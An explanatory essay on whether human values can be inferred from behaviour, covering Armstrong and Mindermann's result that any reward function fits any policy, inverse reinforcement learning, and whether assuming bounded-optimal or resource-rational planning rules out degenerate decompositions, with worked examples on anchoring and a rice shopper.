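# Does assuming that people are optimal within their computational limits make their values identifiable from behaviour?

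## Why behaviour alone does not separate what people want from how they plan

Inferring values from behaviour means working backwards from what people do to what they want. Economists have long done this and call it revealed preference. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and searches for goals that would explain them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions, with applications from car taxes in Denmark to route recommendations in Google Maps.

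The usual method of inferring what people want from their behaviour assumes that they choose well, apart from some random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting things off, forgetting, and misjudging how long a job will take. A program that treats every choice as what the person wanted will therefore infer desires they don't have. One proposed remedy is to assume that people do as well as their limited time, memory and attention allow. That assumption would have to add a lot of information, because behaviour alone does little to separate what people want from how they plan.

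*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting two weeks of work, and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student wanted to submit the paper and underestimated the work. But the same behaviour fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later, or one who overvalues the short term and enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on the last explanation might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

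### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, wrote the problem down with very few moving parts. An environment consists of states, actions, and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. A policy, π, is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, and it is all that observation of behaviour can reveal. A reward function, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. Between the two sits the planner, p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. All of the agent's rationality, bias and limitation goes into p. When

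p(R) = π

the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy. The student who wants to submit and underestimates the work is one decomposition, and the student who loves long nights is another.

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows π and the environment perfectly. The observer can therefore predict everything the person would do, even in situations that never come up, so more data would not solve the problem that follows.

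A reward function R is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it. Rawat and Rust describe a theory as a map from hidden preferences and beliefs to a policy, and ask whether the policy leads back to a single set of preferences and beliefs. In the best case it does. The next best case is a reward function that is unique up to differences that don't matter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count an algorithm as successful if it recovers R up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, since neither affects choices in any environment. For example, four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an agent the same incentives as four states worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In other cases the data may only narrow R down to a set of candidates, which econometricians call partial identification. An assistant can use such a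 set if all the candidates imply the same help for the student, but not if the set contains both "wants to submit" and "wants to fail".

### Every reward function fits

If we assume nothing about the planner, every reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour. Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that ignores its input and always returns π proves this. The theorem also states that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. A researcher who assumes a particular theory of human irrationality will therefore seldom find that the data contradict it, and will usually find a reward function that fits the behaviour whether or not it is the right one.

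Suppose a student rests while the deadline is far off and writes once it is near. This policy, π, is one of four possible policies, because there are two states (far, near) and two actions (write, rest). If all that matters about a reward function is which action it favours in each state, there are also four reward functions. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. For any given reward function, exactly 64 planners produce π, because the planner's output for that reward function has to be π and its other three outputs can be anything. The count is the same whether the student wants to write in both states or in neither. An observer who considers all 256 planners equally likely therefore learns nothing about the reward function from watching the student. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in terms of probability, noting that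 the likelihood of π given a reward function R is a sum over planners, weighted by how probable each planner is, and is undefined without those weights.

Most of the 64 planners are nonsensical. Three degenerate decompositions, which fit the policy perfectly without explaining anything, deserve attention because anyone can build them from π in a line or two.

| Decomposition | What the planner does | What the reward function is | The student, on this account |
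|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and rests and writes by reflex |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Wanted to do exactly this, and succeeded |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Disliked every single action, and took it anyway |

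The first is the indifferent planner from the proof, with a reward function that has no content. In the second, a greedy planner looks for the highest number in each state and finds it on the action that the student in fact took. The third comes from the second by changing two signs. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R): it does with a reward function what the original planner would do with the opposite one. Then

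(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

That argument does not require p to be greedy. Whenever (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too. The sensible account of the student is that they want the paper finished but are bad at starting. The negated account is that they want the paper unfinished but are bad at leaving it alone. Both accounts predict the same choices in every state, so behaviour cannot show which is right, and an assistant that picked the wrong one would consistently work against what the student wants.

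Theorem 1 requires only that an agent have a policy, so it applies to people as well as to things that want nothing. When Armstrong set out the argument in an earlier informal post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a reader objected that the formalism forces reward functions onto things that have none. Armstrong's example was an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a second button. The agent may want the first button and be coerced by the switch, it may want the second and be freed by the switch, or the switch may change its tastes. The reader replied that a pen also behaves differently after someone clicks it, and nobody asks what the pen wants. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't help much with people, who presumably do want things.

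Another reader suggested that if we offer a toddler a choice between a cupcake and a cricket fifty times, and by the end the toddler reliably takes the cupcake, we can conclude that the toddler prefers it. This inference is sensible, but it assumes that toddlers get better with practice at getting what they want, which is an assumption about how they plan.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

Failing to identify a person's reward function matters in practice when an assistant acts on a guess about it. The assistant's regret under a reward function R is the highest total reward that any policy could earn under R, minus the total that its own policy earns under R. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function. Because observing the person's behaviour has ruled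 out no reward functions, this one could be the person's own.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves the bound by pairing each reward function R with its negation, −R. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy that earns a total of V under R earns −V under −R. When the assistant's regrets under R and −R are added together, its own earnings cancel, leaving the gap between the best and worst totals possible under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of that gap. The bound follows by applying this to the R with the widest gap, which is the most that anyone could lose.

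A choice of drinks shows where the half comes from. Suppose someone values the right drink at 1 and the wrong one at −1, and the assistant cannot tell whether the right one is tea or coffee. If it always serves tea, its regret could be as high as 2. If it tosses a coin, it earns 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever drink is right. No policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

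Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then shows the maximum reward. The robot might distrust that reading and bake cakes instead, but if the sensor can be corrupted in any way, the cake reading could be the false one, and the robot cannot tell which without further information. An observer who doesn't know how a person plans is in the same position, because the person's planning can distort how their reward shows up in behaviour as thoroughly as a broken sensor distorts the robot's reward.

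The resemblance is so close that, in NIPS's reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Reviewer 3 pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result as their Theorem 11, and asked in what sense the submitted version was analogous rather than identical. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply did not change the reviewer's mind on this. The reviewer seems to have been right, and in the published paper Armstrong and Mindermann credit the bound to Everitt and colleagues. The bound still holds, but it covers the worst case over every conceivable reward function, including ones that nobody would take seriously, so it doesn't predict that a real assistant would do so badly. It shows only that watching people, with no assumption about how they plan, gives no protection against doing so badly.

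### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems, and a preference for simple hypotheses usually resolves the problem they raise. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring smooth ones. The same approach might work here, because "wants to submit papers and underestimates the work" looks much simpler than "wants to do exactly these ten thousand things in this order".

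Armstrong and Mindermann tested this hope using Kolmogorov complexity, the most general measure of simplicity they knew. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A simplicity prior based on this measure halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program length.

Preferring short descriptions does not rule out the degenerate decompositions, because they need not list the ten thousand things one by one. Suppose the sensible account of the student consists of a short program for the reward function and a short program for the planner. Running the planner on the reward function yields π, so the two together are already a short program for π. We get the first degenerate decomposition by adding an instruction that treats this combined program as a planner that ignores its input, and setting the reward to zero. We get another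 by adding an instruction that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the program outputs, and giving that reward function to a greedy planner. Either way, the degenerate decomposition is at most a few instructions longer than the sensible one.

To make this exact, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable computer language as one in which applying a planner to a reward function, wrapping a policy as a planner or as a reward function, and reversing the signs of both planner and reward function each add at most a small number of bits, k. They prove that all three degenerate decompositions are then within k bits of the simplest decomposition that fits the behaviour, by converting that simplest decomposition into each of them (Proposition 7). They also prove that (−p, −R) is within k bits of (p, R) for any pair that fits the behaviour (Proposition 8).

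Both propositions have proofs, but both depend on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could rig a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and everything else takes pages to write. How to define a reasonable language is an old open problem. In the submitted draft, a similar constant had to satisfy several conditions at once and might have been large, so Reviewer 3 asked for an upper bound. The published version has a cleaner argument but still gives no figure for k. The size of k matters because k works as an exponent. A gap of 3 bits allows the prior to favour one explanation over another by 8 to 1, and a gap of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of code, allows odds larger than evidence normally provides.

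The objection is weak against Proposition 8. A program that seeks the highest number is about as long as one that seeks the lowest, and a reward function is about as long as its negative. The two pairs therefore probably differ in length by only a bit or two, and there is no reason to expect that difference to favour the correct pair. Later observations cannot change the odds either, since both pairs predict the same behaviour. The objection is stronger against Proposition 7. If the sensible decomposition were itself the simplest, a large k would allow the prior to favour it strongly over the degenerate ones.

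Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that any decomposition people would recognise as reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one, so a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate decompositions. They argue for this informally but do not prove it. They doubt that anyone could prove it soon, because defining "reasonable" formally would come close to solving the whole problem.

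Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that a full account of human bias contains an enormous amount of detail. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account has to give the size of this effect for each product and each person, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But detail counts against the sensible decomposition only if it goes beyond the behaviour, and much of this detail is already in π, which the degenerate decompositions also contain. Their case therefore depends mainly on their second argument, which is about where judgements of rationality come from. They cite work in which Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a standard puzzle about gambles and sometimes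 changed their own answer after hearing an argument. If the line between a preference and a mistake varies with the judge, then drawing it in one place takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. They add that philosophers and economists have long searched without success for a simple rule for drawing this line, which they call indicative rather than a proof.

Disagreement between judges does show that singling out one sensible decomposition takes some information beyond π, but it doesn't show how much, and the conjecture requires more than a few bits. Reviewer 3 also began by calling the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, but accepted it after reading the authors' explanation. Even if the conjecture is false, Proposition 8 implies that the sensible account is about as complex as its own negative, which is the worst of the rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann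 argue in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the conclusion.

### What more environments can settle

Inverse reinforcement learning has always had an ambiguity problem, and researchers have made good progress on it. It differs from the problem of separating what people want from how they plan, though the two are easy to confuse.

Amin and Singh use a maze to illustrate the familiar ambiguity, in which different rewards produce the same behaviour. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square on the way, y, is mildly rewarding too. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but an experimenter can learn more by moving the walls. In another layout, the agent stops at y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, so the experimenter learns something about how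 the two rewards compare. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can set the rules of movement at will, the number of experiments needed to recover every state's reward to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states. From every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

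The same pattern holds for agents whose choices contain some randomness. In the standard econometric model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Rawat and Rust note that under this model one can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of how often people take it, and the fit will be perfect. This is a near relative of the reward for doing exactly what was done. It belongs to a family. If r is the true reward, then for any function h of the states, the reward

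r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

produces the same behaviour, where s′ is the next state, E stands for the average over the states that might come next, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Intuitively, the agent receives an advance on arriving somewhere and pays it back on leaving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains an exact description of what a single environment leaves open for agents of this type: these advances, plus any reshuffling of reward among possible next states that leaves its average alone.

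A second environment can help rule out wrong reward functions. Reward functions that predict the same behaviour under one set of movement rules can predict different behaviour under another, because the differences between them no longer cancel out. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, which one environment never could. The result relies on an idealised model of choice that, as the paper acknowledges, real humans do not follow.

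Every result in the last three paragraphs takes the planner as known. The second problem arises when it isn't. Shah and colleagues let the planner take the environment as an input along with the reward, and assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out some explanations of behaviour. For instance, a fixed reward for exact actions will fail if the student acts differently in the same state once the environment changes, unless one counts the environment as part of the state. But the indifferent planner and the negated pair both remain possible. The indifferent planner can return whatever policy fits the behaviour in each environment, and an agent that perfectly maximises R takes the same route as an agent that perfectly minimises −R through every maze that Amin and Singh could build.

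Shah and colleagues therefore made further assumptions. In one version they assumed that the person is close to optimal, and in another that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The impossibility result does not obviously apply to either version. In practice, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but representing the planner with a neural network lost more accuracy than learning it gained.

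Armstrong and Mindermann call additions of this kind normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation cannot supply. They compare the situation to Hume's claim that no description of what is the case implies, by itself, what ought to be. People plainly get past the difficulty in daily life. They judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and they agree often enough that they must share some normative assumptions, whether or not anyone can write them down. (Behaviour here means outward choices. Seeing how someone reached a choice, as with a poker player whose reasoning lay open, might reveal more.)

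If we assume nothing about how people plan, their behaviour is consistent with every reward function. Assuming perfect rationality would remove most of this ambiguity, but people are not perfectly rational. The question is which realistic assumption about their planning would be enough to identify what they want.

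## What it means to be optimal under computational limits

One realistic assumption is that people do as well as anyone could with their time and mental capacity. The idea comes from artificial intelligence, where it began as a goal for engineers. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program performs best, on average, among all the programs its hardware can run.

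### The best program for a given machine

The definition starts from a machine that runs a program one time step at a time. At each step the program receives an observation, updates its memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing while it is still computing. The program will face one of several environments, each with some probability. A utility function, which corresponds to the reward function R, scores what happens. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the machine has a higher average score.

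Thinking uses up time steps, so a slow program and a fast one have different policies even if they would eventually reach the same answer. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer. A perfectly rational player would always make the best move. A program could find that move by searching every line of play to its end, but the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time. No program on that computer plays perfectly. But only finitely many programs fit into, say, 8 megabytes of memory, and some of them play legal chess, so at least one of those must score best under tournament conditions. Any program that achieves this best score is bounded-optimal, although nobody knows which programs do.

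### Why the program matters and not the single decision

Russell and Subramanian could have defined optimality as taking the best action at each moment, as the classical theory of rationality does, or as doing the best thinking before each action. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed something like the second definition. He called it type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating.

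The trouble with Good's proposal, at least as Russell and Subramanian read it, is that choosing how to think also takes thought. Suppose a chess player has a time limit for each move. The ideal deliberation is often very short, because the player need only look at the winning move and check that it wins. But the player can't know which move to look at without looking at others, so finding the ideal deliberation is often harder than finding a good move.

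A program has to serve in every position, so the question of how to think doesn't come up afresh each time. "Look at captures first and stop after three minutes" takes almost no effort to apply, and it will sometimes miss a win. It is still bounded-optimal if no other program the machine could run would score better over the whole tournament. (If the agent only ever faces one decision in one situation, the best program and the best deliberation coincide.)

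A bounded-optimal agent can therefore make plain mistakes. The student who missed the deadline may have estimated the work by remembering how long the last paper took, which is quick and works for most papers. One missed deadline is not evidence that the student wanted to miss it or that the student falls short of bounded optimality. An observer has to ask what rule produced the choice and how well that rule works in other cases.

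### Two ways of writing the assumption

Let M be the feasible set, meaning the programs that the agent can run, and let m be one of them. (Russell and Subramanian use the letter M for the machine itself.) Write V_R(m) for the average total reward that m earns under R, across the environments that the agent might face. The constraint form of the assumption is

choose m in M to maximise V_R(m).

The cost form also subtracts a computation cost c(m), measured in the same units as reward:

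choose m in M to maximise V_R(m) − c(m).

The constraint form is a special case of the cost form, in which programs inside M have zero cost and programs outside it have a cost too high for them ever to be chosen. Russell and Subramanian prove a simple result for each form, for an agent with several procedures that differ in speed and quality, such as a mail-sorting machine with several ways of reading an address. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed cost per second, it runs the procedure whose quality minus time cost is highest.

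For example, suppose someone is choosing a phone contract and has three ways to do it.

| Program | Time | Average value of the contract | Value if each minute costs 0.5 | The same, with contract values doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 minutes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Compare headline prices | 2 minutes | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Read all the terms | 10 minutes | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Someone with a five-minute deadline compares headline prices, and so does someone who has all day but loses 0.5 for each minute. If the contract mattered twice as much, the person with the deadline would still compare prices, because five minutes is too short to read the terms, but the other person would read them.

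In the cost form, multiplying a reward function by a positive number can therefore change behaviour, unless the cost is multiplied by the same number. Amin and Singh could treat this rescaling as harmless.

Either form defines a planner, which takes a reward function, finds the best program for it, and returns the policy that program produces. The assumption is that the person's planner is of this kind.

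### From machines to minds

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply Russell and Subramanian's definition to people. They start with a whole life. Among the minds that a given brain could support, the resource-rational mind m* is the one that leads to the best life on average:

m* = the feasible mind m with the highest E[u(life history)],

where u scores entire life histories and E is the average over how life might go in that environment. This is the constraint form. The world keeps changing while the mind deliberates, so slow thinking already lowers the score and needs no separate charge.

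Nobody can calculate the best mind for a whole life, so Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes. For a single decision, the resource-rational heuristic h* is

h* = the feasible heuristic h with the highest E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

This is the cost form, and the cost is an opportunity cost, because time and attention spent on one decision are not available for later ones. It therefore depends partly on what else the person wants to do. Reading a phone contract, for example, has a higher opportunity cost for someone who longs to be outdoors than for someone with an empty afternoon. In a third version, Lieder and Griffiths replace the true environment with the information about it that a person has from experience and evolution, because heuristics can't adapt to facts outside that information.

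In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) names the two approaches. A cost-theoretic analysis assigns a penalty to the operations each program performs. A panoramic analysis limits the programs to those the agent could feasibly run and evaluates them only by how well the agent does in its setting. Icard's example of a panoramic analysis is a reading experiment by Lewis and colleagues. People saw six strings of four letters and had to report whether all of them were words. The researchers built known delays in the eye and brain into their model, which left only two numbers unspecified: how much evidence a reader gathers before looking at the next string, and how much before answering. M was the set of all such pairs of numbers. The experiment rewarded speed and accuracy, so the researchers did not need to add a further penalty.

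A panoramic analysis works well when a researcher can list everything that competes for a resource. Time and energy have too many uses to list, so the researcher assigns a penalty for using them, which represents all the uses left off the list. Icard describes penalties based on the energy neurons consume, the number of computational steps, and the amount of information a policy uses.

Engineers and psychologists usually fix the reward in advance and look for the program. In the reading study, for example, the experimenters set the payoffs themselves. Inferring values means working backwards from the program's behaviour to an unknown reward.

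### Anchoring as the best use of a few steps

Anchoring is an apparent irrationality that the assumption can explain as a consequence of limited time. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below it, and then estimated the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, the anchor, and don't adjust far enough.

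Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, asks how far people ought to adjust their estimates from an anchor. In the model, people have a rough belief about which percentages are plausible, but they can consult it only by comparing candidates. They start at the anchor and repeatedly consider small random changes, which they are more likely to accept if the new value is more plausible than the old one. After enough steps, the estimate no longer depends on the anchor. But each step takes time, so the best number of steps minimises the expected loss from time spent plus the expected loss from error.

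Suppose, in a simplified version, that a person's belief centres on 40 per cent, the wheel shows 10, and each adjustment halves the remaining gap. The penalty is 1 for each percentage point of error and 5 for each adjustment.

| Adjustments | Estimate | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
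| 3 | 36.25 | 3.75 | 15 | 18.75 |

The person should stop after two adjustments and answer 32.5. If the wheel shows 65, two adjustments are again best, and the answer is 46.25. The answers are almost 14 points apart, even though the person's belief and desire for accuracy are the same in both cases. If the penalty for each adjustment were only 1, four adjustments would be best, and the answers would be about 38 and 42.

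Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) had already suggested that it might be best to stop adjusting while the answer is still biased towards the starting value. The later model implies that people should adjust less when taking longer is heavily penalised and more when errors are, and two experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found this pattern.

An observer who assumed perfect rationality would have to conclude that people who saw a low number wanted to give a low answer. On the bounded-optimal account, they wanted to be accurate and quick. But the observer can't tell from two adjustments how much accuracy matters to them in absolute terms. Two is the best number whenever the penalty for an adjustment is between 3.75 and 7.5 times the penalty for a percentage point of error, whatever the size of the two penalties.

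### What the definition leaves open

"As well as possible" has no definite meaning until we specify the feasible set, the penalty for computation, the distribution of environments, and the level at which optimisation happens. Icard warns that any behaviour is optimal under some choice of these, so each choice must be justified independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

The anchoring model depends heavily on its feasible set, in which every program starts from the anchor. A program that ignored the wheel and started from 35, for example, would have an error cost of 5 before any adjustment and would beat every program in the table. If people can run that program, anchoring on a wheel of fortune is just a mistake. The model explains why people adjust too little, but it assumes that they start from the wheel's number.

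Researchers must choose both the form and the size of the penalty for computation. The anchoring model uses the simplest possible form, a fixed penalty per step. Researchers often estimate the size from the same behaviour they want to explain. Icard points out that they typically have to use the same exchange rate between computation and reward for every program, which restricts their freedom to invent penalties that make a particular choice look optimal. This restriction applies only once they have chosen what to count, such as seconds, steps or bits.

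A program is judged by its average performance, so the distribution of environments matters. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is always 10 seconds, the agent should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, that procedure finishes in time in only 30 per cent of cases and is worth 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes in time in half of cases and is worth 0.25, and no other choice or sequence does better. An observer who saw only an occasion when the deadline fell at 10 seconds would think that the agent had settled for too little. Lieder defends starting from the anchor in a similar way. When someone in ordinary conversation asks whether a quantity is above or below some number, the number is usually a clue to the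 quantity. Starting from it could therefore be a good habit overall, even though it fails when the number comes from a wheel of fortune.

The last choice is whether the optimising is done by evolution, by learning or by the person when deciding. Lieder and Griffiths say that people almost never solve the optimisation problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly solved it already, and people inherit or acquire a simple rule. This avoids the regress in Good's proposal. But the rule may suit past conditions better than present ones, and a person may be slow to respond when the stakes change. If evolution did the optimising, it maximised reproductive success, which may not be what the person wants.

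### How it differs from noise, lists of biases and satisficing

The econometricians' model of noisy choice is also called Boltzmann rationality. In it, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(β × value of the action),

where a higher β means fewer errors. The chance of a mistake depends only on how much the options are worth, and not on how hard it is to find out. Take two chess positions in which one move wins and every other move draws. In one the win takes a single move, and in the other it takes twelve. A Boltzmann-rational player misses both wins equally often, whereas a player with limited computation almost always finds the first and usually misses the second. Boltzmann noise also has no way of producing the pull of the anchor, except by treating answers near the anchor as more valuable. The two ideas do overlap, since Icard derives the Boltzmann formula as the best policy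 under one particular information cost.

Another approach is to collect named biases, as psychologists have done since the 1970s, and correct for each one. Lieder and Griffiths object that the list of proposed heuristics has grown so long that it is hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation. Bounded optimality would at least predict when a bias should appear and how large it should be. Some of the detail that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, such as stronger anchoring for one product than another, might then follow from what people know and what their time is worth. But bounded optimality cannot account for errors that don't come from making the best use of limited resources, whereas a list of biases can include them.

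Satisficing, an idea of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths describe someone who wants to win at least $5, has seven gambles to choose from, and takes the second without looking at the rest because it pays at least $5.50. We can't tell from that choice how the person would rank the second gamble against the five they never saw. As a theory of planning, satisficing also doesn't explain how the person arrived at the $5 target. The economists Baumol and Quandt, whom Icard quotes, called it maximisation "with only constraints and no maximization".

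Bounded optimality can sometimes supply the missing threshold. Suppose the prizes are known amounts, equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10, and each look costs 80 cents. The best rule is to stop at the first prize of $6 or more, because at $6 the average gain from one more look is 80 cents. If a look costs 20 cents, the threshold rises to $8. An observer who knows the cost of looking can work out the optimal threshold, and then needs some other explanation for a person who stops at $3.

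### Turning the assumption into a prior

Armstrong and Mindermann's likelihood for a reward function needs a probability for each planner, and bounded optimality offers a way to assign them. An observer gives zero probability to every planner that is not the best use of some feasible set M under some cost c, and spreads the rest over the pairs (M, c) according to what seems plausible about human minds. The likelihood of a policy π becomes

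P(π | R) = the total probability of all pairs (M, c) for which the best program for R produces π.

An observer who is unsure about a person's memory, speed and dislike of effort can therefore still learn something about R if π is likely under some reward functions and unlikely under others.

For this to restrict anything, M and c must stay the same for every reward function. Otherwise any planner would qualify, because for each R we could choose an M that contains only the program we wanted. Opportunity costs make this condition hard to meet, because they depend on what else the person values. Treating c as fixed is reasonable when the candidate reward functions differ only over a small decision, such as which phone contract is better, but less reasonable when they differ over what the person wants from life. Lieder and Griffiths's lifetime version avoids this problem because it has no separate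 cost, but it requires the observer to reason about an entire life.

The prior is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because behaviour alone can't show that a person's planner has this form. It is also too strict for its supporters in psychology to accept as a literal description. Lieder and Griffiths expect people to fall somewhat short of the optimum, because evolution and learning have limits too. If they are right, a prior that allows only planners at the optimum rules out the true one, so a cautious observer would also give some probability to planners that are close to it.

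## What the assumption rules out when the limits are known

Armstrong and Mindermann mention a prior of this kind in passing. They think it could in theory explain many biases as good uses of limited computation, but that this would be extremely difficult in practice. Part of the difficulty is finding out what people can compute (the feasible set M) and the computation cost c. To see how much the assumption could achieve at best, we can suppose that the observer already knows both exactly.

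Under this assumption, an observer who knows a person's computational limits also knows their planner, and only has to find the reward functions for which the observed behaviour is best within those limits. A small invented example shows whether this rules out each degenerate decomposition.

### A shopper and two packs of rice

On every trip, a shopper chooses between two packs of rice, placed left and right at random. On 80 per cent of trips the packs are the same size, so the one with the lower price is better value. On the other 20 per cent, the pack with the lower price is smaller and costs more per kilo. The shopper can run four programs, and always takes the pack with the lower price.

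On the sensible account, the shopper wants good value but finds long division too much trouble. Suppose the better-value pack is worth 15 pence more to them than the other. Comparing tags finds the better-value pack on 80 per cent of trips and takes effort equivalent to 3 pence, so the program scores 0.8 × 15 − 3 = 9. The table gives every program's score under this reward function and four others.

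| Program | Cost | Wants good value (15) | Wants poor value (−15) | Wants nothing (0) | Wants the lower tag (1) | Wants the lower tag (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left pack | 0 | 7.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Compare price tags | 3 | 9 | −15 | −3 | −2 | 12 |
| Work out the price per kilo, take the cheaper | 7 | 8 | −22 | −7 | −6.2 | 5 |
| Work out the price per kilo, take the dearer | 7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −6.8 | −4 |

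A bounded-optimal shopper runs the program with the highest score in the column. Only two of these reward functions lead to comparing tags.

In the constraint form, a deadline replaces the costs and leaves the shopper time to compare tags but not to divide. M then contains only the first two programs. Someone who wants good value scores 7.5 by taking the left pack and 12 by comparing tags, so they again compare tags.

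### Wanting the opposite

The assumption excludes the planner in the negated decomposition, because that planner seeks the lowest reward. This alone doesn't rule out the opposite reward function, which might still fit the behaviour when combined with the planner we have assumed. It doesn't fit the behaviour in the table, because a shopper who wanted poor value would work out the price per kilo and take the pack where it was higher.

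We can check this more generally. Suppose the same program m is best for both R and −R. Then, for every other feasible program m′,

V_R(m) − c(m) ≥ V_R(m′) − c(m′)

−V_R(m) − c(m) ≥ −V_R(m′) − c(m′).

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves c(m) ≤ c(m′). A reward function and its opposite can therefore both fit only if no available program has a lower c than the one the person ran. The shopper who compares tags spends 3 pence that they could have saved, so a reward function and its opposite can't both fit their behaviour. A shopper who just takes the left pack reveals much less. They might value the better pack at anything from −14 to 10 pence, because within that range thinking costs more than it gains. In the constraint form, R and −R can both fit only if all feasible programs earn the same reward under R.

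Ruling out the negated account is the assumption's clearest gain, because a preference for simple explanations could not do so. Assuming perfect rationality also rules it out, so the gain is not specific to bounded optimality.

Simulations by Shah and colleagues suggest how much a push in the right direction can matter. They trained a neural network to infer the planner and the rewards together, from simulated agents with various biases moving around small grids. When they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, acting on the inferred rewards earned 86.4 per cent of the maximum on average. Without that first step it earned 2.6 per cent. Yet for optimal agents, the version without the first step was better at predicting moves in new layouts, with 72.4 per cent accuracy against 63.6. It had learned to predict the agents while learning almost nothing useful about what they wanted.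 (A score near zero, rather than far below it, suggests that the inferred rewards were mostly unrelated to the true ones and not exactly reversed.)

### Wanting nothing

The zero reward function was originally paired with a planner that ignores its input. The assumption excludes that planner unless every feasible program behaves in the same way, as in the knee-jerk reflex. But in the constraint form, the zero reward function still fits the behaviour, because every program earns 0 and comparing tags is therefore as good as any other. Assuming perfect rationality leaves the same problem, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal, as Amin and Singh note.

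The cost form closes this gap for anyone who did more than the minimum. A shopper who wanted nothing would take the left pack and save the effort. In general, if m is the best program, then for every feasible m′

V_R(m) − V_R(m′) ≥ c(m) − c(m′).

When a person chooses an option that takes more computation, the extra reward must be at least as large as the cost of the extra computation. Costly deliberation is therefore evidence that the person wants something, and the cost gives a minimum for how much was at stake. Comparing tags costs 3 pence more than taking the left pack, so a shopper who compares them must get at least 3 pence more of whatever they want by doing so.

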